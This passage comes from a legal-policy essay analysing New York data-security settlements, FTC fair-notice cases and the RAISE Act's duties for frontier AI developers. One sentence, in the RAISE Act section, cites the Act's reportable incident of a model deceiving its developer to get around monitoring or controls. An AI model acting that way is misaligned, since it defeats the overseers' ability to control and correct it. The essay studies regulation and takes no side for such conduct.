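The New York Attorney General and the state Education Department investigated together and found failings in six areas. Illuminate had left old accounts open and written access keys into its source code. It had not encrypted stored student data, monitored properly for intruders or promptly repaired high-risk vulnerabilities. It had no policy for deleting student data, and its first count of the victims was incomplete. The criticism of the source code has the same weakness as the criticism of EyeMed's passwords. Three of the five keys the attackers obtained had appeared in the code at some point, but Illuminate never learned how the attackers got them and found no sign that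 anyone had broken into its code repository.

The company had promised to avoid most of these failings. Its contracts with New York school districts committed it to closing departing employees' accounts automatically, keeping credentials out of source code, encrypting student data and fixing material vulnerabilities promptly. It had also signed a public Student Privacy Pledge in 2016 and advertised this to parents and educators. Like EyeMed's own ban on shared logins, these promises are better evidence than the VPN comparison, because a company that has contracted to take a precaution can hardly call it excessive.

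The settlement with New York, California and Connecticut totaled $5.1 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). New York received $1.7 million, or about $1 for each affected student. Insurance Journal (2025) put California's share at $3.25 million, which leaves about $150,000 for Connecticut.

### Which law New York used

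New York's findings against Illuminate rely on Education Law section 2-d and its regulations, along with section 349 and section 63(12). They do not mention section 899-bb of the SHIELD Act, which the New York Attorney General had named as a basis for the EyeMed investigation.

The settlement does not explain this, but the type of data stolen may. The SHIELD Act protects specific kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers and biometric data. The settlement lists none of these among the data taken from Illuminate. Section 2-d is much broader in its coverage of personally identifiable information in student records. The office had seldom used that law. WSGR Data Advisor (2025) called this case the second major enforcement action under it. The California Attorney General's complaint over the same breach did cite a general data security statute, along with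 the state's student and medical privacy laws.

Unlike the SHIELD Act, New York's education rules name a security standard. Section 121.9 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires contractors that receive student data to adopt practices that "align with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", a widely used guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The findings do not cite that paragraph, however. They cite others, which require contractors to follow the schools' own security policies, limit internal access to student data, maintain reasonable safeguards and use encryption.

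The omission may be because the framework describes outcomes, such as managing users' credentials and monitoring networks, and lets each organization decide how to achieve them. Showing that a company's practices don't "align" with it could therefore take about as much argument as showing that they are unreasonable.

The encryption rule is much easier to apply, because it only requires checking whether Illuminate had encrypted the backups. Section 2-d lists encryption, firewalls and password protection among the safeguards associated with industry standards, according to the New York State Senate's copy. The two agencies didn't need to show that encryption would have stopped this theft, and it might not have, since a cloud service will often decrypt data automatically for anyone who presents a key with the right privileges.

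The more specific education rules helped with encryption and access, while the findings on monitoring and unrepaired vulnerabilities seem to depend on the duty to maintain "reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards". The SHIELD Act imposes the same duty, though here it comes from another statute, and naming the NIST framework made little visible difference to it.

The framework may have mattered indirectly, because schools must write security policies that align with it and contractors must comply with those policies. The New York State Education Department has also had to draft an amendment to replace version 1.1 of the framework with version 2.0, whereas the meaning of "reasonable" can change without an amendment.

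### Known problems left unrepaired

In January 2020 and again in February 2021, Illuminate's security vendor warned it about a large number of apparently inactive user accounts and many passwords that never expired. The vendor rated the problem "High risk", which on its scale meant that a malicious event was highly likely and could do severe or catastrophic damage. It recommended policies for deleting unneeded accounts, but Illuminate did not fully adopt them until early 2022, after the attackers had used a former employee's key to get in.

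The vendor had examined Illuminate's internal systems, not AWS, and its warning concerned one internal server. Illuminate could therefore have replied that nobody had warned it about the system the attackers entered. That defense would be weak, because a company that learns it is forgetting to close accounts in one place ought to check the others, but that inference is not explicit in the findings.

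The evidence against BCHP is more direct. Ledda (2026) reported in *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* that a 2023 audit had found no incident response plan, no standard security tools and no common security policies. BCHP's data security executives had also known for at least two years before the breach that an archive of more than a million patient billing records was unencrypted. The archive, which contained Social Security numbers and medical and financial information, stayed largely unprotected until hackers stole it in 2024.

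Such knowledge matters because an open standard leaves room to argue about whether the risk was foreseeable and the safeguards sufficient. Here, as in the Personal Touch case, it settles both questions. The audit also came before the breach, so it is hard to accuse the office of hindsight. The main remaining question is whether the company responded fast enough. Two years is a long time to leave an archive unencrypted, particularly as protecting stored records should be simpler than introducing MFA across a working business.

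An audit may not estimate what a repair would cost, though, and a company with twenty findings has to choose which to fix first. The cases also don't establish a deadline for repairs. Personal Touch had ten months between its outside assessment and the attack, and Illuminate had nearly two years after its first warning. The office also criticized a much shorter delay. In April 2022 Illuminate's vendor gave the company an A- overall but identified several new high-risk vulnerabilities, and Illuminate didn't enter them in its tracking system until July 15.

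If an audit can become the best evidence against a company, some companies may prefer not to commission one. The law partly offsets that incentive by making risk assessment part of compliance, and DFS penalized EyeMed for having no adequate assessment. But a company could still choose an undemanding auditor. AI developers would present the same problem, because an investigator could learn from their own test results and outside evaluations which weaknesses they knew about before releasing a model.

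### Dividing fault between BCHP and XTIUM

The attackers reached BCHP through XTIUM, its network security provider. They entered XTIUM's systems in August 2024 and gained access to the networks of 18 clients, according to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026). They stole BCHP's records of about 825,000 New Yorkers and 62,871 Connecticut residents.

BCHP learned on September 6 that hackers had got into the systems of its contractor, XTIUM, and the hackers used XTIUM's access to enter BCHP's own systems on September 10, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Boston Children’s Health Physicians Pays $5.15M to Settle Data Breach Lawsuit*. Four days might have been enough to suspend that access, the kind of step an incident response plan should cover.

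The two states held each company responsible for the safeguards it controlled. XTIUM had not adequately protected or monitored its remote-support tool, and it still could not determine how the hackers had got in. It had also put its own employees' data at risk, including that of 200 employees in New York. BCHP was responsible for the unencrypted archive and the gaps in the audit.

BCHP was also held responsible for how it had managed its security vendor, XTIUM. The audit had found that BCHP had no program for assessing the vendor and had not clearly established the vendor's responsibilities. When a contract leaves those responsibilities unclear, each company can assume that the other is watching a particular system. Section 899-bb's example on vendors suggests that a company that outsources its security still has to supervise it.

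The companies agreed to pay $2.1 million to New York and $540,000 to Connecticut. Those totals aren't broken down by company, so they don't show which one the states blamed more. Only BCHP faces a suspended penalty, of $1.04 million to New York and $260,000 to Connecticut. The two companies also agreed to pay $5.15 million to settle a class action, nearly twice the combined payments to the states.

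Illuminate was a contractor for schools, and the Perry Johnson companies were contractors for health care providers. The education rules apply directly to such companies, and the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations extend a contractor's data protection duties to its subcontractors.

Press accounts of the BCHP and Perry Johnson settlements do not name the statutes involved. Ledda quotes the phrase "reasonable safeguards" from the findings about XTIUM. That phrase matches the SHIELD Act, but HIPAA has similar wording. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how the office reasons about security than of what section 899-bb requires.

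### Perry Johnson's unread recordings

In March 2023, hackers used a coding employee's credentials to enter a Perry Johnson remote-access system that lacked MFA. They then collected more passwords from unencrypted files and used them to reach other systems, according to *Medical data breach settlement requires reforms after 4.2 million New Yorkers affected* (2026). Security software recorded their activity, but nobody had configured it to alert the security staff, Smalley reported in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (2026). The companies learned of the breach about two months later, when the hackers contacted them.

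The breach affected 13.3 million people, including 4.2 million in New York (Ledda, *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty*, 2026). The first count was about 8.95 million (IntelFusions, *Medical data breach hit 13.3M, states settle for $300K*, 2026). The true number may be higher than 13.3 million, because the hackers also opened files in shared storage that the companies never reviewed. Patients received notices between October 31, 2023 and February 8, 2024, and the office found that this delay broke New York's notification rules.

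Illuminate and Perry Johnson both had software that detected the intruder, so each could have claimed to have a detection safeguard. The office looked at whether anyone acted on the detections. Having the software may have weakened the companies' position, because they had already taken on the expense of detection, and setting up an alert or reading a list of 44 events would have added little to it. The recordings also gave investigators a dated account of the opportunities the companies had missed.

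### From an open standard to one company's duties

Illuminate's settlement is the clearest example of the office turning a general standard into instructions. The settlement never cites the SHIELD Act, but it requires a written security program that closely follows the Act's description. Almost any company could adopt that part unchanged. The more specific duties respond to what went wrong at Illuminate.

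| Safeguard described in section 899-bb | What happened at Illuminate | What Illuminate must now do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manage staff and control access | A former employee's key still worked | Remove access promptly when people leave, rotate keys and audit compliance yearly |
| Check whether safeguards are sufficient | The company did not fully act on its vendor's warnings | Fix or mitigate critical and high-severity vulnerabilities within 30 days of detection |
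| Detect and respond to attacks | Nobody reviewed 44 suspicious events | Monitor for unusual behavior and alert security staff |
| Erase data that the business no longer needs | It kept data from at least three districts after their contracts ended | Offer schools contract terms that require deletion within 90 days, plus 90 days for backups |

The 30-day limit for repairs binds Illuminate for seven years, but it doesn't appear in section 899-bb. It is also far shorter than the delays that led to the settlement, so it doesn't show when another company's delay becomes unreasonable.

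The settlement also uses technical standards from outside the law. Illuminate must follow Amazon's published best practices for access keys wherever feasible and rate vulnerabilities on an established industry scale. These standards are easier to apply than the NIST framework because each covers a narrow task. Illuminate may replace some of the access-key measures with an equivalent, widely adopted alternative, but the head of its security program must approve the choice and explain it in writing. DFS's MFA rule has a similar exception.

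That person must have suitable expertise and report to the chief executive and the board at least twice a year. These reports make it harder for senior managers to claim that a warning never reached them. At BCHP, security executives knew about the archive and left it unencrypted, a problem that a reporting line alone would not have fixed.

The settlements differ more in how the state checks compliance. New York accepted an officer's certificate from EyeMed, but Illuminate must hire an independent auditor within a year and give the state the report within two weeks of completion. It must commission three more yearly reports and hand them over on request. The auditor must judge whether the safeguards suit the company's size, activities and data, so an outside professional makes the first judgment about what is reasonable. Perry Johnson must carry out yearly risk assessments and penetration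 tests. Stephen Breidenbach, a privacy lawyer, told Ledda that the settlement also involves auditing the companies to make sure they comply.

Illuminate's settlement has no suspended penalty, so if the company breaks it, the state must bring a case and ask for a penalty. The states agreed on an amount in advance with BCHP and Perry Johnson. Perry Johnson's suspended $9.7 million is about 32 times the $300,000 that the companies must pay regardless.

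That gives the Perry Johnson companies a strong reason to carry out the reforms, but it does much less to deter other companies from neglecting security. New York's $100,000 share comes to about 2 cents per affected New Yorker, compared with roughly $2.55 in the BCHP and XTIUM case. Perry Johnson may have been unable to pay more, but the published accounts give no reason. A suspended penalty also has little force unless the state can detect violations, so its value depends heavily on how good the audits are.

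## How much legal weight the settlements carry

The duties in these settlements bind only the companies that accepted them. Another company that still protects passwords with SHA-1 has not violated the Wegmans settlement. If the Attorney General sued that company, the office would have to prove that its safeguards were unreasonable, and could not offer the Wegmans finding as proof. No judge weighed the evidence behind that finding, and companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny what the office concluded.

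A company's decision to settle is also weak evidence of who would have won in court. EyeMed paid a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum penalty, so even a company with a fairly good defense might have settled.

Other companies still have to guess what the attorney general's office will object to, and the settlements are the fullest record they have. American lawyers have argued for years about how much legal weight such a record carries, mostly in relation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, a consumer protection agency, uses a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" against companies with poor data security and has settled nearly every case.

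### Can settlements work like common law?

Common law is law that judges build up case by case, with each decision guiding later ones. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work in much the same way. The agency publishes each settlement with its complaint and rarely contradicts earlier settlements. Lawyers who advise companies treat these documents as precedent. Joel Winston, who worked at the FTC for more than thirty years before entering private practice, told Solove and Hartzog that lawyers there seemed to "analyze literally every word of the complaint and order". The FTC's demands also became more specific over time, which made them easier to predict. The Atlantic Council reached a similar conclusion after examining 47 FTC cybersecurity cases from 2002 to 2024.

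Solove and Hartzog concede that the settlements have no formal force as precedent and that the FTC often investigates in secret. But outsiders can comment on an FTC settlement before it becomes final, and commissioners sometimes publish dissents. New York has neither check, because Section 63(15) does not provide for public comment and a single elected official decides whether to accept an assurance. The comparison with common law is therefore weaker there.

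Hurwitz (2015), in *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, criticizes the FTC for working through individual cases instead of rules, arguing that this approach lacks features that common law needs to produce legitimate rules. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, lists several shortcomings: each settlement stands alone, includes little analysis of why the conduct broke the law, and never explains what would have been lawful. Other companies can learn from the reasons a judge must give for rejecting a claim, but when an agency finds a company's security adequate, it has no settlement to publish.

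Both positions can be right, because Solove and Hartzog care mainly about prediction and Hurwitz about authority. Settlements help a lawyer advise a company on what the office is likely to do, but an uncontested finding is poor evidence of what the law required, which a judge needs to know when deciding on a penalty. The problem Sperry raises makes prediction harder too. A lawyer can learn from EyeMed's settlement that the office objected to eight-character passwords and allowing six login attempts on a mailbox containing many Social Security numbers, but not whether ten characters and four attempts would have been enough.

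Sperry also argues that companies settle with the FTC because they expect to lose. The agency can try a case before its own administrative judge and then hear the appeal itself. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, observed in 2013 that for nearly twenty years the FTC had sided with its own staff in every such appeal. New York's Attorney General must instead persuade a state judge, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply there. But the office can demand documents and testimony before it sues, which Sperry identifies as another source of pressure to settle.

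Hurwitz suggested that the FTC could instead treat a company's lack of a data security policy as an unfair practice in itself. Section 899-bb partly takes this approach by describing a program that companies can adopt. A missing program is fairly easy to prove. But most of New York's cases concern companies that had some security and fell short, so arguments about what is reasonable are unavoidable.

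### Fair notice in the Wyndham case

The Constitution's due process guarantee prevents the government from punishing people under a law that gives no fair notice of what it prohibits. The hotel company Wyndham tried to use this rule against the FTC.

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole the payment card information of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, let hotels store card details in readable text, and allowed easily guessed passwords. At least one hotel's system used "micros" as both the username and the password. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required.

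The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defense. Judge Ambro (2015), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, explained that how much notice a company is due depends on who interprets the law. When judges must defer to an agency's interpretation, companies are entitled to know it with "ascertainable certainty", partly because the agency may choose a stricter reading than a judge would. When a judge interprets the statute directly, the standard is much lower for laws that regulate business, which fail only if they are "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The lower standard applied to Wyndham because it had insisted, seven times, that no FTC interpretation deserved deference.

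The federal statute met that standard because its test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Ambro accepted that some cases would be borderline, but a company has no right to a law precise enough to eliminate them. The law only has to let the company foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. Wyndham's case was not close to borderline, because the FTC accused it of having no firewall at those points, rather than a weak one. Ambro wrote that the risk should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

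Ambro also looked at what Wyndham could have read beforehand. The FTC had filed complaints against other companies, and every allegation in its complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched one in the case against Wyndham. Ambro thought such complaints could help a company recognize that it might be liable. But he agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders, which admit no liability and set out what a company must do in future, were "of little use" for working out what the law required.

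New York's settlements put both kinds of material into one document. The findings resemble an FTC complaint and give other companies some warning. The promises resemble a consent order. EyeMed, for example, agreed to regular penetration tests although the office had not criticized its testing, so the promise is weak evidence that the law requires them.

*Wyndham* does not bind New York's courts, but its reasoning suits section 899-bb quite well. The section gives the Attorney General no power to make rules, so a judge would interpret it directly, and its fourteen examples are more informative than the word "unfair". An argument that the section is too vague to enforce against anyone would probably fail. A company facing a penalty over a fine point such as password length would have a better case, particularly if the Attorney General sought a very large penalty. Ambro noted that civil laws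 with "quasi-criminal penalties" may have to be clearer, though he did not know what penalty Wyndham faced.

The lower standard also has a disadvantage for the Attorney General. It applies because the judge decides what the statute means, so the office can't expect a judge to accept its interpretation just because a dozen settlements repeat it. Ambro also didn't test the FTC's facts in *Wyndham*. He was ruling on allegations, and he left open whether the company's security had been unlawful.

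Section 349's new definition of an unfair practice, as Gibson Dunn quotes it, contains almost the same cost-benefit test that Ambro examined in the federal statute. New York judges may therefore find *Wyndham* helpful when they apply that part of section 349, though section 899-bb contains no such test.

### The unenforceable order against LabMD

LabMD, a medical laboratory, tested samples for cancer. Someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against LabMD's policy. This exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people to other users of the network. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

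The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The SHIELD Act uses nearly the same formula. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had broken the law, but objected that the order held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

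To explain the problem, Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order in court. The FTC complains that LabMD's program lacks some measure, x. An expert for LabMD testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Since the order doesn't mention x, the judge can't tell which expert has read it correctly, and the FTC can't show by "clear and convincing" evidence that LabMD disobeyed. If the judge tells LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC can return to court to demand y and then z, until the judge is more or less running the company. Tjoflat thought the FTC might easily have enforced a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs.

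Tjoflat objected to punishing a company for disobeying an order that had not told it what to do. That objection does not apply to a first lawsuit under section 899-bb, because the Attorney General would be enforcing the statute, not an order, and would normally have to show only that a violation was more likely than not. Experts could still disagree about x in such a lawsuit, but courts routinely resolve disagreements like that in ordinary negligence cases, and Tjoflat himself traced the FTC's standard to negligence law.

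*LabMD* is more useful as a guide to writing settlement terms. EyeMed's promise to keep network logs for a year and Illuminate's 30-day limit for repairing serious vulnerabilities are specific enough for a judge to check, while a bare promise to maintain a reasonable program is not. Two things help the office. Companies agree to these terms, whereas LabMD fought its order, and section 63(15) doesn't rely on contempt of court. A broken assurance counts as evidence in a new lawsuit under the original law, where a judge would have to decide what was reasonable anyway.

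Vague wording would matter more for a suspended penalty. If the Perry Johnson companies skipped a yearly risk assessment, the state could point to the missing document and demand the $9.7 million. But in a dispute over whether their overall security was reasonable, the companies would have good reason to hire an expert, and the court would have to hold the kind of hearing Tjoflat imagined.

The FTC responded to *LabMD* by making its orders more specific. In 2019 it issued seven orders that combined a general security program with measures such as yearly staff training, encryption and patch management. Sperry was not satisfied, because a company could carry out every listed measure, suffer a breach and still be accused of having an inadequate program. But broad orders may have more legal support than Tjoflat's opinion suggests. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially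 Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* points out that he did not discuss "fencing-in", a long-standing doctrine that the FTC has used to defend such orders.

LabMD had gone out of business by the time it won, which helps explain why so few companies fight.

### New York's suit against National General

The suit against National General and its owner, Allstate, could give a New York judge the chance to interpret section 899-bb. In 2020 attackers began taking driver's license numbers from National General's online quotation site. The company took more than two months to detect the breach. According to CyberScoop, the state alleges that the company never notified almost 12,000 people whose numbers the attackers obtained. A second and much larger breach followed in January 2021, through a quotation tool for independent insurance agents.

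The state's main accusation is that National General failed, after the first breach, to check whether other parts of its system exposed the same kind of information, and that this made the second breach possible. Insurance Journal's *New York Sues National General and Allstate Over Data Breaches* (2025) reported that the alleged security failures continued after Allstate took charge of National General's data security. The state also accuses National General of misrepresenting its security practices, according to National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Sues Insurance Companies Over Multiple Data Breaches* (2025). Bailey reported Allstate's reply that it fixed the problem years ago.

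Under Ambro's reasoning, National General should have treated the first breach as a warning of the second. But Bloomberg Law dates the first to between August and November 2020, so the company may have had only about two months to search its other systems. A judge might therefore have to decide how quickly a reasonable company investigates and repairs a known weakness, which the settlements leave unclear.

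DFS believed the attacks were part of a "systematic and aggressive campaign" to steal such data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lawsuit* (2025). That could support either side, because an insurer that knew about the campaign in time could more easily have foreseen an attack, but the campaign also suggests that other insurers had missed the same weakness.

Judge Kaplan's decision to return the case to state court did not interpret section 899-bb. The defendants had also argued that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act overrides the state's claims. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Kaplan held that such a defense can't bring a case into federal court, which leaves the defendants free to try it in state court. If the defense succeeds, or if they show they complied with another regime that section 899-bb accepts, the state court may never have to decide what "reasonable safeguards" means.

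New York judges seem willing to let the Attorney General's consumer protection cases proceed. In July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of the office's suit against the operator of the payment network Zelle, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) reported. She ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, so the decision is little help in proving that a security program was unreasonable.

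Eight other car insurers settled in October 2025, agreeing to penalties of between $1.85 million and $3 million each after a joint investigation by the Attorney General and DFS, according to Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025). Their quotation tools had a "pre-fill" function that let anyone who entered a few details about a person retrieve sensitive information, potentially including that person's driver's license number.

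These settlements work much as Solove and Hartzog describe. An insurer whose website still fills in driver's license numbers for any visitor can predict how New York will react. The settlements are less helpful for interpreting section 899-bb, because the investigators found violations of DFS's more detailed regulation. They also came more than four years after the attacks on National General, too late to warn the company.

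### Breaches, luck and hindsight

Because most inquiries start with a breach, the settlements leave out companies with weak security that haven't been attacked or haven't noticed an attack. They also leave out companies that were breached despite good security, if the office investigated and took no action.

This makes it hard to tell from the settlements which failings matter most. If 60 percent of all companies delete their logs too early, and this has no effect on their chance of a breach, then about 60 percent of breached companies will have done so, and investigators will keep finding the problem. A reader of the settlements might take early deletion as a sign of unusual carelessness, even though it is just as common among companies that weren't breached.

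Knowing how an attack succeeded also makes it look easier to foresee. That objection doesn't apply in cases like BCHP's, where earlier audits had revealed the weaknesses, but the office cited no earlier warning about EyeMed's password rules.

The FTC's cases have the same bias. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (Becker, 2020) describes its unfairness cases as claims against companies that have already had a breach. The FTC did sue D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, without identifying any customer whose data had been accessed. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claims because, as Sperry recounts, the FTC had shown only "a mere possibility of injury". Section 899-bb doesn't require proof of injury, so the Attorney General could in principle act before a breach. The new ban on unfair practices in section 349 would be harder to use that way, because the Attorney General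 would have to show that substantial injury was at least likely.

The office also chooses which breaches to pursue. Even twenty settlements a year would cover about 1 percent of the Social Security number incidents companies reported in 2022. Winston told Solove and Hartzog that the FTC likewise pursues only a small fraction of violators and picks cases that will send a message to others.

Bambauer (2021) argues that regulators should concentrate on "low-hanging fruit", and gives the example of the password "solarwinds123", which protected a server that the software company SolarWinds used for its updates. Hindsight and fair notice are much smaller problems with failures this obvious, because nobody needs to see a breach to know that the password is bad. Wegmans' publicly accessible customer files are a similar case. But a regulator who pursues only obvious failures leaves companies guessing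 about the difficult ones.

### What the Attorney General's guides can fix

Published guides can fill some of these gaps. Ambro found that the FTC's 2007 security guidebook helped give Wyndham notice because it advised against many of the practices the FTC later sued over, even though it did not state that the law required any particular practice. The Attorney General's April 2023 guide could give companies the same kind of notice in New York.

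A guide written for businesses also reaches people who don't read settlements, which largely avoids a problem Ambro raised. He wondered whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied FTC complaints, and the agency could give no example of having told the public to do so.

However, the office's April 2023 advice couldn't have given notice to companies that were breached before it was published. These include EyeMed, Wegmans, National General and Illuminate, as well as Perry Johnson, whose systems hackers entered in March 2023. But hackers stole BCHP's unencrypted archive in 2024, more than a year after the office had published advice on encryption.

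The guide is least helpful on questions of degree, such as how quickly a company must introduce MFA or which of twenty audit findings it should fix first. The office can also ask for more than the guide recommends. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (Rybnicek and Wright, 2014) argues for formal guidelines in the FTC's competition work, where the agency had also relied on individual cases. The Attorney General could issue binding rules under section 899-bb only if the legislature granted that power. Without such rules, a company that follows the guide can tell a judge that it took the state's own advice, which should be good evidence of reasonable care but is not a complete defense.

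## What New York law lets the Attorney General judge in AI safety

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a safeguards duty for AI developers much like the SHIELD Act's. The legislature removed that duty in March 2026, before the law took effect. It is now doubtful that the Attorney General can penalise a developer under the RAISE Act for weak safeguards alone, and the power to do so depends mostly on more general laws.

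### The safeguards duty that the legislature removed

The June 2025 text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or by a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement.

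These rules were similar to section 899-bb. Each developer needed a written safety protocol describing "reasonable" protections against critical harm. These had to include administrative, technical and physical protections for the security of its models, the same three categories the SHIELD Act uses. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after it stopped deploying the model. Those records would have given an investigator evidence for judging whether the protections were reasonable.

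Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Wyndham had made a similar complaint about the FTC. The Third Circuit's answer to Wyndham suggests that the original duty might have survived in court, at least in clear cases, though penalties of up to $30 million would have strengthened a developer's case for more precise notice.

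The second chamber approved the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the new text, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten matters, including applying mitigations and "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The law therefore still refers to adequacy, but as a subject the developer must write about.

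| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer describes its mitigations and how it reviews their adequacy |
| Deployment | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban; the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys |
| Test evidence | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
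| False statements | Prohibited if the developer makes them knowingly | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Injunctions and declarations | None listed |

The text of the deleted ban did not make the developer's own judgment decisive, so a court could have found the risk unreasonable even if the developer sincerely disagreed. The amendments therefore removed more than MultiState implies when it describes the ban as covering models that the developer had determined to be too dangerous.

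### Four grounds for a penalty

Section 1427, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer on four grounds:

- It fails to publish or submit a compliant document. The required documents include the framework, a transparency report for each new model, and summaries for DFS of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models.
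- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident. The deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As with the SHIELD Act, the statute doesn't define a single violation. A developer that released five models without a test its framework promised would face a maximum of $1 million if the omission is one violation, or $13 million if each release is a violation. It is also unclear whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has penalised an earlier one.

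The ground for unreported incidents is narrow because most of the incidents that the Act defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't usually have to report a misuse filter that keeps failing without hurting anyone. Data-breach notices, by comparison, regularly give the Attorney General a reason to look at a company's safeguards.

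AI incident reports go first to DIGIT, the new Department of Financial Services office that administers the RAISE Act. DIGIT must consider passing them to the Attorney General, but it can decide not to. The June 2025 version of the Act sent them directly to the Attorney General.

The Attorney General will need other ways to find out that a developer has ignored its framework. In September 2026 the office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November it announced an AI unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

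The office can also use its existing subpoena powers, but it may find less than it would have under the first version, because developers no longer have to keep test records that would let an outsider repeat the tests. They must keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years.

### Can a weak framework break the law?

A hypothetical developer tests each new model with fifty questions about biological weapons. If the model answers too many, the developer adds a filter, and three executives decide whether the filter is adequate. The developer's framework explains all this in detail, and the developer follows it exactly and reports the results truthfully. Outside experts think that the questions are too easy and that anyone with some patience could get around the filter.

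On a narrow reading of the Act, this developer has broken no rule. None of the four grounds mentions weak safeguards, and the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" without setting any itself. The legislative history supports this reading, because lawmakers passed an explicit safeguards duty and then replaced it. A judge would probably be reluctant to read that duty into the current text.

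On a broader reading, the Attorney General could argue that a framework promising only to review mitigations "as appropriate" is too vague to meet the requirement to describe "in detail" how the developer reviews their adequacy. But a framework could meet that requirement by describing a poor process in detail, such as one that relies on fifty easy questions and three executives. The office could perhaps enforce a very low minimum by objecting to a framework with no mitigations at all, because such a framework could hardly describe how the developer applies them.

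The rule on misleading statements is more useful to the office. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless claim gets no protection. Suppose the developer wrote that its filter reliably stops experts, although its own testers had beaten the filter in an afternoon. A court would have to look at the tests to decide whether the claim was false and whether the developer could reasonably have believed it. This is close to the BCHP case, where the company had already learned of its weaknesses from an audit.

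The developer could avoid that inquiry by claiming less, such as by stating only that three executives had approved the filter, which would be true. It couldn't hide what its testers had found, because its transparency report must summarise the results of the assessments made under its framework. But it could publish the bad results and release the model anyway, unless its framework prohibited that.

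The findings at the start of the March 2026 text also offer some support for the broad reading. In them, the legislature warns of catastrophic risks unless developers build advanced AI with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is the language of negligence law. But the legislature's stated intent is "to create more transparency", and the findings don't order anyone to take due care. They don't add a fifth ground for a penalty, though a judge could use them to interpret an unclear provision.

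The text supports the narrow reading much better. The Attorney General can judge adequacy under the RAISE Act mainly where the developer has made a promise or a claim about it. For example, if a framework prohibited release until outside experts agreed that the filter worked, the office could investigate whether they had. The office was in a somewhat similar position with EZcontactsUSA, except that the shop could have said nothing about security, while a large frontier developer has to publish a framework.

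### The incentive to promise less

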